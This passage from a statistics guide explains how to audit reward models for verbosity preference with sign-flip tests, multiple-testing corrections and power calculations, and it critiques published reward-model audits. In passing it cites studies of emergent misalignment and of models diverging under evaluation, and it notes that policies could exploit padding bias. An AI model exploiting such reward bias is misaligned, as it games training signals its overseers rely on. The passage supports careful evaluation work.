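Three other tests are common for paired data. The sign test counts only how many differences are positive. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution, assuming the differences are normally distributed. The table gives their two-sided p-values for the eight reward differences and for Darwin's maize.

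| Test | Information used | Eight reward differences | Darwin's 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Signs | 0.289 | 0.007 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Signs and ranks | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Sign-flip | Signs and sizes | 0.039 | 0.053 |
| Paired t-test | Signs and sizes, assumed normal | 0.026 | 0.050 |

The sign test gives the largest p-value for the reward differences and the smallest for the maize. Six of the eight reward differences are positive, which is unremarkable for eight coin tosses, since 74 of the 256 possible patterns are at least as lopsided. The sign test ignores the size of the differences, so it does not account for the two negative reward differences also being the two smallest. In Darwin's maize data, the two negative differences are among the larger ones, so ignoring size makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

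The sign test is still the natural choice when a model returns only verdicts, but it discards information when scores are available. Pitman shows that if the differences are normally distributed and the sample is large, the sign test needs about 100 pairs to match the power of a t-test with 64.

The Wilcoxon test agrees exactly with the sign-flip test on the reward differences. The negative differences have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The sets of ranks that add up to 3 or less are the empty set, {1}, {2}, {3}, and {1, 2}, and these correspond to the same five patterns as before. On Darwin's data the tests disagree because ranks shrink the gap between a large difference and a middling one. An auditor who wants the average preference in points needs the actual sizes of the differences.

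The t-test gives a smaller p-value for the reward differences partly because of ties. As Fisher noted for the maize, a smooth curve in effect counts only half of the patterns that tie with the observed total. Two of the five patterns in the upper tail are ties, and counting each as half would give a p-value of 0.031, much closer to the t-test's 0.026. The rest of the gap comes from the t-test's assumption that the differences are normally distributed, which eight pairs are too few to check.

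The two tests differ more when there is an outlier. If the largest reward difference were 12 instead of 1.2, the mean would rise from 0.5 to 1.85. The t-test's p-value would also rise, from 0.026 to about 0.24, because the outlier would increase the standard error by a larger factor than the mean. The sign-flip p-value would stay at 0.039, since the same five patterns would make up the upper tail. But most of the mean would then come from one pair, so the auditor should examine that pair before reporting the result.

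The tests also have different null hypotheses. According to documentation from the University of Oslo, the t-test's null hypothesis is a mean difference of zero, while the sign and Wilcoxon tests' is a median difference of zero. A reward model could score the verbose response slightly higher in most pairs and much lower in a few, which would give a positive median difference and a negative mean difference.

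For a large audit, Pitman's normal approximation is a useful check on the program. It divides the total by the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

$$z = \frac{\sum d_i}{\sqrt{\sum d_i^2}}$$

For the reward differences, $z$ is 4.0 divided by 1.94, or 2.06, which gives a p-value of 0.039. This is close to the sign-flip p-value partly by luck, because the approximation is reliable only when no single difference dominates the sum of squares, and here the difference of 1.2 contributes 38% of it. With several hundred ordinary pairs, a large gap between the two p-values probably means there is a bug.

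### Natural pairs

Unlike rewritten pairs, natural pairs have no response that is meant to be the verbose one, and their gap in length may be five words or five hundred, so the test needs a small change. The two responses in pair $i$ can be in any order. Let $r_i$ be the first response's score minus the second's, and let $x_i$ be the first response's feature count minus the second's. The statistic is the mean of the products $r_i x_i$, and the test flips the signs of these products at random. The order doesn't matter because swapping the responses reverses the signs of both $r_i$ and $x_i$, which leaves their product the same.

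Suppose the eight reward differences came from natural pairs in which the longer response had 200, 150, 90, 20, 160, 40, 10 and 110 extra words, in the same order. Multiplying each reward difference by the number of extra words gives 240, 120, 45, −6, 144, 16, −1 and 66. The absolute values of the negative products add up to 7. Only four sets of absolute values add up to 7 or less (the empty set, 1, 6, and 1 with 6), so the two-sided p-value is 8/256, or 0.031.

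Dividing the sum of the products, 624, by the sum of the squared word gaps, 110,400, gives the slope of a line through the origin, which is 0.57 points per 100 extra words. Flipping signs doesn't change the denominator, so the test on the products is also a test of this slope.

Alternatively, the auditor can multiply each $r_i$ by only the sign of $x_i$. This gives the ordinary reward difference, the longer response's score minus the shorter one's, and the p-value is again 0.039. The sign version gives a gap of five words as much influence as a gap of five hundred, while the full product lets a few very unequal pairs dominate. Using log differences in length for $x_i$ is a reasonable compromise. Pairs of equal length contribute zero in every version. With any version, a small p-value for natural pairs shows only that length and score are associated.

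### Comparing two reward models

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten leaves its p-value unchanged, because every mean in the reference distribution grows by the same factor. Scale does matter when an auditor compares two models by subtracting one's reward difference from the other's for each pair and flipping the signs of the results. If the second model's scores were double the first's, the subtraction would give the first model's eight differences again, with the same p-value of 0.039. The second model would seem to have a significantly stronger preference for verbosity, even though both models rank every set of responses identically.

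Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, used paired sign-flip tests to see whether image classifiers separated their classes better as training went on. The first measure of overlap between classes had units of length, and lengths in the networks grew during training. With that measure, 5,633 of 12,375 tests were significant, and every significant result from the first pass through the data was in the wrong direction. With a measure that did not depend on scale, 2,707 were significant.

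Before comparing two reward models, an auditor should divide each model's scores by their standard deviation over the same set of ordinary responses. The same applies when comparing one model before and after a correction, since retraining can change the scale of its scores.

### A confidence interval

The sign-flip test can also give a confidence interval, the range of average preferences that fit the data. To test whether the true preference could be 0.1 points, we subtract 0.1 from every difference and run the test again. If the true preference is 0.1, the shifted differences should be symmetric around zero. For the eight pairs, the shifted differences are 1.1, 0.7, 0.4, −0.4, 0.8, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the p-value is 18/256, or 0.070. This is above 0.05, so 0.1 is inside the 95% confidence interval.

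Repeating this for other values gives the following results:

| Preference tested | p-value | Inside the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | No |
| 0.04 | 0.047 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.055 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.070 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.063 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | No |

The 95% interval contains every value that the test does not reject, and here it runs from 0.05 to 0.90. The t-test's interval is similar, from 0.08 to 0.92. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the verbose response wins 51% of the time at a reward difference of 0.05 and 71% at 0.90. Eight pairs are therefore enough to reject a preference of exactly zero but too few to tell a trivial preference from a strong one.

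A program can find the endpoints by trying values in small steps. If it draws sign patterns at random, it should reuse the same patterns at every step so that the p-value doesn't vary randomly between steps.

Software often computes the interval with a bootstrap instead, as both evalci and Du do. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the differences with replacement and records how much the mean varies. Because this procedure differs from the sign-flip test, its interval can disagree with the sign-flip p-value, especially with few pairs. For Du's text classifier, the bootstrap interval ran from 0.76 to 1.20 points, which excluded zero, while the sign-flip p-value was 0.24. Resampling three similar numbers can only produce means close to those numbers, so the narrow interval was no more trustworthy than the p-value. The R package CIPerm builds intervals from permutation tests, but only for two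 separate groups, so an auditor with paired data may have to write the short search loop.

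## When the test misleads: skewed differences, related pairs, many features and sample size

If the reward differences are symmetric around zero and the pairs are independent, a sign-flip test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time. This limit applies to each test separately. Real audits often have skewed differences, several pairs from each prompt and many features to test. The number of pairs also determines how small a preference the test can detect.

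### Skewed differences

Suppose that padding a response usually raises its score by 1 point, but one time in ten the padding introduces a mistake and the score falls by 9. The mean difference is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-9) = 0$$

so on average the padding gains nothing. In a sample of ten pairs, however, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that every difference is +1. Only 2 of the 1,024 sign patterns are then as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is 0.002.

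The test correctly rejected its null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric around zero, since the padded response scores higher nine times in ten. But a small p-value alone does not show that the reward model scores padded responses higher on average when there are few pairs and the differences may be skewed.

Larger samples reduce the problem. Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, prove that even with very skewed differences, the false positive rate when testing for a mean of zero approaches the chosen level as the number of pairs grows. The pairs must be independent, and a few pairs must not dominate the total variance. If the differences are symmetric, the rate stays at or below the chosen level for any number of pairs, even when some pairs vary much more than others. The table gives the rates for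 the example, where the true mean is zero.

| Pairs | Test wrongly favours the padded response | Test wrongly favours the concise response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 0.2% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 1.0% | 6.8% |

Even at 100 pairs, most of the errors are in one direction.

Statisticians often recommend dividing the mean by its standard error before permuting. In a test that shuffles responses between two independent groups, this corrects, in large samples, for false positives that arise when the groups differ in spread. In the basic sign-flip test it has no effect. Flipping a sign leaves the square of a difference unchanged, so the sum of squares $Q$ is the same for every pattern. With $m$ as the mean of $n$ differences, the standardised statistic is

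$$t = \frac{m\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{Q/n - m^2}}$$

which always increases with $m$. It therefore ranks the sign patterns in the same order as the mean does and gives the same p-value.

Switching to another test doesn't help either. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test because its question scores are bounded and far from normal. That is a good reason to avoid a t-test, but the Wilcoxon test also assumes symmetry, and ten differences of +1 again give a p-value of 0.002. Du suggests other non-parametric tests or Bayesian methods for severe skew, but no method can recover the missing −9s from ten identical differences without outside information. An auditor would need 29 pairs for a 95% chance of drawing at least one −9.

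The best precaution is to plot the differences and read the pairs with the largest ones. The auditor should also report both the mean difference and the share of pairs in which the verbose response scored higher. For the imaginary reward model these are 0 and 90%, and either number alone would give the wrong impression.

### Related pairs

An auditor who has only 50 prompts might pad each response in four ways to get 200 pairs. But if elaboration raises the reward model's score for an answer about tax law, all four padded versions of that answer will probably score higher, so the four pairs partly repeat the same information.

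Let $\rho$ be the correlation between differences from the same prompt, and $k$ the number of pairs per prompt. The variance of the mean is then larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 200 pairs carry as much information as about 80 independent ones. If the auditor flips all 200 signs separately, the reference distribution is too narrow and the false positive rate is about 22% instead of 5%. Even an unlimited number of rewrites of these 50 responses would carry only as much information as 100 independent pairs, while 200 prompts with one rewrite each would provide 200.

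The solution is to add up the differences for each prompt and give each total a single random sign. Suppose the eight reward differences from the worked example (1.2, 0.8, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6) came from four prompts, two from each in that order. The totals are 2.0, 0.2, 1.3 and 0.5. All four are positive, so 2 of the 16 sign patterns are as extreme as the observed one and the p-value is 0.125. Flipping the eight differences separately gave 0.039. With four prompts, the p-value can never be below 0.125, however many rewrites each prompt has.

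Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, apply this method to a comparison of language models. Their benchmark has 136 tasks in configuring software deployments, and the tasks form 14 families whose members share structure. If $d_i$ is the difference between two models' results on task $i$, the statistic is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} \sigma_f \sum_{i \in f} d_i$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the sign for family $f$. There are only 16,384 sign patterns for 14 families, so a program can try them all. Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 75.0% of the tasks and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 52.9%, and 24 patterns were at least as extreme as this result, a p-value of 0.0015. Against Claude-Sonnet-5, which solved 72.8%, 9,728 patterns were at least as extreme and the p-value was 0.59.

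Adding up the differences gives larger groups more influence, and the families in FDE-Bench range from 3 to 18 tasks. An auditor who wants every prompt to count equally can average the differences within each prompt instead. If all prompts have the same number of pairs, the two methods give the same p-value.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines why training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. One condition produced 2,100 answers from 83 prompts. Nadaf also treats the prompt as the unit of analysis, because answers to the same prompt are correlated.

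Results can be fragile when there are few groups. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) analyses 84 responses for each of 20 test items. One effect had a p-value of 0.025 by a large-sample formula but 0.18 when the researchers resampled whole items. They attribute the rise to a few resamples in which a rare outcome almost disappeared and the standard error became unstable. They keep 0.025 as their main result. The effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, which supports their view, but 20 items are probably too few to settle the question.

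Prompts can also be related to each other. If an audit uses ten templates and fills each with five topics, the 50 prompts may provide closer to ten independent observations. The auditor should then flip the signs of all the differences within a template together, which raises the minimum possible p-value.

### Many features

With natural pairs, an auditor can test the reward difference against every structural feature on a list. Wu's list has 13. If the reward model ignored all of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

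$$1 - 0.95^{13} = 0.49$$

The chance is usually lower for real features because they are correlated, but it is still well above 5%.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the features that the auditor reports as significant. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $j$ with $0.05\,j/m$. The last rank at or below its limit marks the cutoff, and every feature up to that rank counts as significant. Suppose that six of the 13 p-values are below 0.05:

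| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0038 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0077 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0115 | No |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0154 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0192 | No |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0231 | No |

The method keeps the first four features, including the third, because the fourth is within its limit.

Holm's method, which Nadaf uses, is stricter. It limits the chance of even one false alarm and makes no assumption about how the tests are related. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example, two features remain significant.

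Benjamini-Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Majhi, who used it on sign-flip tests of image classifiers, assumed this kind of dependence and then checked the results with the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which allows any dependence. The correction kept 254 of the 2,707 significant results. It divides each limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is 3.18 for 13 tests, and would leave only one feature significant in the example.

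Part of that loss came from the small number of pairs. Each of Majhi's tests had eight paired differences, so no p-value could be below 0.0078. The tests came in groups of 45, and no result in a group could pass the stricter correction unless at least 31 of the group's p-values were at this minimum. An audit of 13 features can have the same problem, because it needs at least ten independent pairs for any p-value to fall below Holm's first limit of 0.0038.

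The largest-statistic method also controls the chance of a single false alarm, but it takes account of the actual correlations between features. Let $d_{ij}$ be the reward difference for pair $i$ multiplied by that pair's difference in feature $j$. The auditor first calculates a statistic for each feature:

$$z_j = \frac{\left|\sum_i d_{ij}\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_{ij}^2}}$$

The program then draws one random sign for each pair and applies it to that pair's products for all 13 features at once. It recalculates the 13 statistics and records only the largest. After $B$ draws, the adjusted p-value for feature $j$ is

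$$\frac{c_j + 1}{B + 1}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of draws in which the largest statistic was at least $z_j$.

Using the same signs for every feature keeps the features as closely related in the random draws as they are in the data. If all 13 features were copies of word count, the 5% cutoff for the largest statistic would be about 1.96, the same as for a single test. If they were unrelated, the cutoff would be 2.88. For real features, it usually falls somewhere in between. Drawing separate signs for each feature would treat copies as unrelated and set the cutoff too high.

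Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares matters here, although it makes no difference for a single feature. Without it, character counts, which differ by hundreds, would have the largest statistic in almost every draw, and a feature such as headings would almost never be significant.

Auditors also have to decide which tests to correct together. Nadaf groups tests if a researcher could have picked the best result from among them, and does not correct a hypothesis fixed before the experiment. By this rule, an auditor who names word count as the main feature in advance can test it at 5% and correct only the other 12 tests. This is reasonable if the auditor keeps a dated record of the choice, since readers otherwise can't tell whether the auditor chose word count after seeing the results.

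Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for features to retest with rewritten pairs, where a few false alarms do little harm. Holm's method or the largest-statistic method is safer for a public claim that a reward model rewards a particular feature.

### Adjusting natural pairs for other features

Regression can separate length from correlated features such as lists, and Hemerik and colleagues show how to combine regression with sign flips. Let $r_i$ be the reward difference for pair $i$, $x_i$ the difference in words and $z_i$ the difference in list items. The model is

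$$r_i = \beta x_i + \gamma z_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and the null hypothesis is that $\beta = 0$. There is no intercept because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of every difference.

Take the eight natural pairs from the worked example and suppose that their longer responses also had 4, 3, 1, 0, 3, 1, 0 and 2 extra list items. The test has four steps:

1. Predict the reward differences from list items alone. The slope is $\sum r_i z_i / \sum z_i^2 = 12/40$, or 0.30 points per item. Subtract the prediction from each reward difference.
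2. Predict the extra words from list items in the same way. The slope is 2,080/40, or 52 words per item. Subtract this prediction from each word difference.
3. Multiply the two remainders for each pair.
4. Add up the products, then flip their signs at random and compare the totals.

| Reward difference | Extra words | Extra list items | Reward remainder | Word remainder | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
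| 1.2 | 200 | 4 | 0.0 | −8 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 3 | −0.1 | −6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 1 | 0.2 | 38 | 7.6 |
| −0.3 | 20 | 0 | −0.3 | 20 | −6.0 |
| 0.9 | 160 | 3 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 1 | 0.1 | −12 | −1.2 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 | 10 | −1.0 |
| 0.6 | 110 | 2 | 0.0 | 6 | 0.0 |

The products add up to zero, so the p-value is 1. Without the adjustment, the same pairs gave a p-value of 0.031 and a slope of 0.57 points per 100 words. In this invented data, list items account for the whole association between length and score.

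Statisticians call each product a score contribution, where "score" means the derivative of the log-likelihood, not the reward. Each contribution measures how strongly one pair supports a positive or negative $\beta$. The method also works for models that return only verdicts, because logistic regression has score contributions too.

Skipping the second step and multiplying the reward remainders by the original word differences would make the test miss real effects. The total would still be zero, but the individual products would be much larger, so their random totals would spread about 2.5 times as widely. Hemerik and colleagues prove that removing the predictable part of the tested feature gives the correct false positive rate in large samples.

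In small samples this test still rejects too often. De Santis, Goeman and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in generalized linear models with robustness to misspecified variances*, trace the problem to the randomly flipped totals, which vary slightly less than the observed total. Their solution is to divide each total by its own standard deviation, which depends on the signs. With one adjusting feature and equal error variances, the standard deviation for signs $s_i$ is proportional to

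$$\sqrt{\sum \tilde{x}_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum s_i \tilde{x}_i z_i\right)^2}{\sum z_i^2}}$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the word remainder. The second term is zero for the observed signs and usually positive for random ones, so the division makes up for the missing variation. The R package flipscores implements this version. Two related papers extend the approach. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) uses one contribution per subject when there are repeated measurements, which would suit several pairs per prompt, and *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models* (2026) derives confidence intervals.

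De Santis and colleagues prove that in large samples the test stays valid even if the assumed variances are completely wrong, but the part of the model that predicts the average reward difference must be right. If scores flatten for long responses, as Zhao and colleagues found for one reward model, a straight line may leave part of length's effect in the remainders.

Features missing from the model are a more serious problem. Hemerik and colleagues note that omitting a variable may do no harm if it is independent of the tested feature, but usually invalidates the test if the two are correlated, even with unlimited data. Accuracy and clarity are likely examples of such correlated variables. Adding a human rating of accuracy to the model would help, but a noisy rating removes only part of accuracy's influence.

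Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If an auditor tests word count after adjusting for character count and sentence count, hardly any variation in length is left to test. The auditor should adjust for features that could make a longer response score higher for some reason other than its length. Even then, a significant result shows only that length and score are associated.

### Sample size and size of effect

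If the verbose response wins in 60 of 100 independent pairs, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057. This doesn't show that the reward model is indifferent to verbosity, because a 95% interval for the true win rate runs from about 50% to 70%. That range includes anything from almost no preference to quite a strong one.

Power is the probability that a test detects a preference of a given size. If the true win rate is 60%, an audit with 100 pairs has only 46% power. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The figures in the last column are calculated for normally distributed score differences.

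| True win rate of the verbose response | Pairs for the sign test | Pairs for the sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 498 |
| 60% | 194 | 123 |
| 70% | 47 | 29 |

For planning purposes, the number of pairs for the sign-flip test is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. The auditor can estimate $d$ from a small pilot, or choose the smallest preference worth detecting.

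Related pairs and multiple features both increase the number of pairs required. With four rewrites per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 within each prompt, the requirement rises from 123 pairs to about 308, from 77 prompts. With independent pairs but 13 features, meeting Holm's strictest threshold takes about 217 pairs.

Very large audits have the opposite problem, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. With 10,000 independent pairs, a standardised effect of 0.02 gives a p-value of 0.046. If the differences are normally distributed, the verbose response scores higher in just 50.8% of pairs. Reward Auditor guards against this with a minimum effect size that the user chooses.

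*Alignment Forecasting* sets such a minimum from data. The study looks for fine-tuning runs that make a language model misaligned, and it requires both a significant test and an average change above

$$\hat\mu + K\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes after six harmless fine-tuning runs on subjects such as geography and music theory. An audit of verbosity could do the same with several sets of control pairs in which a rewriter rephrases each response at the same length. A verbosity preference would count only if it exceeded the changes that rephrasing normally causes. The auditor would have to choose $K$ in advance.

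The choice of effect size measure can change the apparent strength of a result. In one of Nadaf's comparisons, across 75 prompts, the first step of training on insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material. The p-value was 0.0001, the minimum possible, but the effect size measured by Cliff's delta was only 0.075 on a scale from −1 to 1. Cliff's delta ignores the pairing, and the prompts differed from each other far more than the two conditions did. Dividing the mean paired difference by its standard deviation, estimated from the published confidence interval, gives an effect size of about 0.5.

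Paired measures can mislead in the other direction. Nadaf warns that a standardised effect can become arbitrarily large as the standard deviation approaches zero. If padding raised every score by about 0.01 points with a standard deviation of 0.005, the standardised effect would be 2, a large effect. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.01-point difference makes the verbose response only 50.2% likely to be preferred. Reporting the mean difference in points and the share of wins alongside the standardised effect prevents this confusion.

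A small preference for length can still do harm because padding is easy to add. If 100 extra words raise the score by a tenth as much as a real improvement does, adding the words may still be easier for a policy than making the improvement. The auditor should compare the preference with the usual spread of scores among different responses to one prompt to see how much padding could change their ranking.

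### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test checks for a preference in only one direction, here for verbose responses. For 60 wins in 100 pairs, its p-value is 0.028, compared with 0.057 for a two-sided test. It also needs fewer pairs for 80% power at a true win rate of 60%, about 153 instead of 194. However, it cannot detect a preference for concise responses. If the verbose response won only 40 of 100 pairs, the one-sided p-value would be 0.98, and the auditor might wrongly report that the reward model has no length preference.

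Reward Auditor's one-sided test suits its question, but a verbosity audit should usually be two-sided, especially after a correction for length bias, because the correction can go too far. Auditors can still use the sign of the mean to report the direction of a significant result, as Majhi does.

Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the scores raises its false positive rate from 5% to 10%, because the auditor would have accepted an extreme result on either side. Skewed differences also make one-sided tests riskier. In the example with 100 pairs, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level for a preference for padding has a false positive rate of 5.8%.

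### Reporting checklist

A report of a verbosity audit should give readers enough detail to repeat the test and judge its result:

- the reward model and its version, the chat template and the input limit
- the claim (association, effect or bias) and, for bias, the standard
- the source and number of prompts, the number of pairs per prompt, and how many pairs the auditor discarded and why
- how the auditor built the pairs, including the direction of rewriting and the results for any control pairs
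- the unit whose signs the test flipped, such as a pair, prompt or template
- the test statistic, whether the test was one-sided or two-sided, and the number of sign patterns, with the random seed if the program sampled them
- the mean difference in points with a confidence interval, the standard deviation, and the share of pairs in which the verbose response scored higher
- a plot of the differences, with a note on any pair that changes the conclusion
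- every feature tested, including those without a significant result, and the correction for multiple tests
- for natural pairs, the features in the adjustment and the likely influences that it leaves out
- the smallest preference the audit had an 80% chance of detecting, and the smallest that would matter in practice
- which of these choices the auditor made before seeing the scores
- a file with both scores for every pair, so that others can run a different test

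## What audits of reward models have found

Published audits have found that some reward models score padded answers too high and some newer ones score them too low. One leading model gave opposite results on two sets of chat questions. These differences come partly from the models and partly from what each audit compared.

### Does expansion weaken correct choices?

Zang and colleagues ran their Reward Auditor on 26 reward models, using pairs of right and wrong answers from RM-Bench. They altered the pairs in ten ways. Five of the changes add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors to the prompt. The other five alter the responses through synonyms, Markdown formatting, translation, translation with added structure, or "length extension", which makes the responses longer and more detailed.

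For each pair, the researchers calculated the model's Bradley-Terry probability that the right answer wins, before and after the change. They subtracted the second probability from the first, so a positive difference means that the model's confidence in the right answer fell. The audit reports the standardised effect size and the p-value from a sign-flip test on these differences.

The test is one-sided because Zang and colleagues argue that a change needs no remedy unless it lowers the model's confidence. That is reasonable for typing errors, but a model's confidence in an expanded answer might rise only because the answer is longer.

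The paper also doesn't state which responses the researchers expanded, although its notation alters both. This matters a great deal. Suppose that the right answer scores 2.0, the wrong one scores 1.0, and the reward model adds 0.5 points to any expanded response:

| Expanded response | Score difference | Confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 73% |
| Both | 1.0 | 73% |
| Right answer only | 1.5 | 82% |
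| Wrong answer only | 0.5 | 62% |

The same verbosity preference can raise confidence, lower it or leave it unchanged. If the researchers expanded both responses, a fixed bonus for length would cancel out, and any effect would come from something else, such as changes in content.

The paper's own example of length extension also changes the content. The original answer correctly gives the 23rd of a month that starts on a Monday as a Tuesday, but the expanded version gives it as a Wednesday. A reward model should score the expanded version lower, regardless of how length generally affects its scores.

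An auditor could use the same scores to test whether verbosity affects reward, by running a two-sided sign-flip test on the reward differences between expanded and original responses.

### The same models on different benchmarks

On RM-Bench's chat pairs, length extension significantly lowered the confidence of 4 of the 26 models, the fewest for any change to the responses. Markdown formatting affected 9 models, synonyms 20 and translation 22. SOLAR-10.7B had by far the largest length effect, at 0.774. The table shows that results were quite different on other sets of pairs. Its last two columns give effect sizes, and negative values mean that confidence rose.

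| Test pairs | Models with a significant loss | SOLAR-10.7B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 4 | 0.774 | −0.382 |
| RM-Bench, code | 0 | 0.019 | −0.130 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 0 | −0.047 | −0.098 |
| RM-Bench, safety (should answer) | 6 | −0.223 | 0.120 |
| RM-Bench, safety (should refuse) | 7 | −0.415 | −0.133 |
| RewardBench, chat | 20 | 0.275 | 0.420 |
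| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 12 | −0.081 | 0.398 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 19 | 0.107 | 0.502 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that RewardBench, an older benchmark, exposes weaknesses better, and suggest it may contain more conversations that need long or structured answers. A length effect measured on one benchmark may not hold on another.

SOLAR's large effect on chat may come from how its scores were calculated. It is a language model trained directly on preferences, so its implicit score compares the probability it gives a response with the probability a reference model gives it. Where no reference model was available, the researchers used the trained model's probability alone. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one, so longer responses tend to score lower whatever their quality. The paper doesn't say which models were scored this way, but SOLAR also favoured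 plainer answers in RM-Bench's original results.

The audit included three language models that compare responses and give a verdict. Their prompt had an instruction to ignore length and formatting, so their results reflect how well they follow that instruction as well as their default preferences.

### Reading the significance stars

Stars in the results mark p-values below 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, but a larger effect doesn't always have more stars. In the chat results, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has a length effect of 0.190 without a star, while Llama3-8B-IDRM has a smaller effect of 0.162 with a star.

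The correction for multiple tests could explain this. Zang and colleagues use a group-aware version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method. For ten tests, the limit at rank $k$ is

$$\frac{0.05\,k}{10\,w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated probability that change $i$ has no effect. If changes to responses usually do harm, their weights are low and their limits are more generous. A weight of 0.5 doubles the limit. The paper doesn't give the weights it used, so readers can't reproduce the stars exactly.

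The ordinary method, with every weight equal to 1, does reproduce the difference between these two models. The paper's accuracy figures for chat change in steps of 1/129, which implies 129 pairs. With that many pairs, the Gemma model's p-value would be about 0.016. This is above its limit of 0.010, which is the limit for the second-smallest of that model's ten p-values, and none of the other nine meets its limit either. The IDRM model's p-value would be about 0.034, which is within its limit of 0.035 because six of that model's other p-values are smaller.

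Other stars are harder to explain. The synonym effect of 0.109 for the generative model Qwen3-8B has a star, although its p-value with 129 pairs would be about 0.11 even before correction. Four of this model's ten effects are identical to three decimal places on RM-Bench and RewardBench, which suggests a copying error. In the RewardBench 2 safety results, three negative effects have stars, although a one-sided test for lost confidence cannot find a negative effect significant.

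The one-sided test also misses some large effects in the opposite direction. With 129 pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's effect of −0.382, a gain in confidence, would have a two-sided p-value of about 0.00005. In uncorrected two-sided tests at the 5% level, length extension would significantly lower the confidence of four models and raise that of four others. If 0.05 were divided by all 260 tests in the chat table, the only length effects still significant would be the losses for SOLAR and Eurus-RM-7b and the gain for the Skywork model.

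Zang and colleagues chose a sign-flip test because many of the differences were far from normally distributed. For length extension on chat, 13 of the 26 models failed a normality test. The normality test combines skewness with heavy tails. Of the two, only skewness can invalidate a sign-flip test, so a separate measure of skewness would have been more useful.

### Does the audit predict how policies turn out?

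Zang and colleagues also tested whether a poor audit result predicts trouble in training. They took five reward models with low risk on the chat audit and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies, one on clean prompts and the other on altered prompts with instructions that pushed its responses towards the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts on logic, accuracy and depth alone.

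The policy from altered training beat its clean counterpart less often when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation −0.881). The change in the reward model's plain accuracy had a correlation of only −0.261 with the same win rates, so the loss of confidence was the better predictor in this experiment.

Choosing models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. If every high-risk model did worse than every low-risk one but the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would still be −0.76. With 100 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. The training prompts came from the same benchmark as the audit, so the result may not hold for other prompts.

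The experiment provides little evidence about verbosity because the altered training combined several kinds of change and the comparison measured answer quality, not length. To test whether a verbosity preference makes policies wordier, researchers would need to train policies on reward models that differ in that preference and then count the words in their answers.

### Verbose answers to mathematics problems

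Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested verbosity more directly in *One Bias After Another*, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be more verbose, which raised the average to 477 words.

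Five reward models had to choose between the correct and incorrect solutions, first with the short correct version and then with the verbose one. A model that cared only about correctness would be equally accurate both times. All five showed statistically significant length effects, but the effects differed in direction. The table gives the accuracy of three of them:

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Change in points |
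|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |

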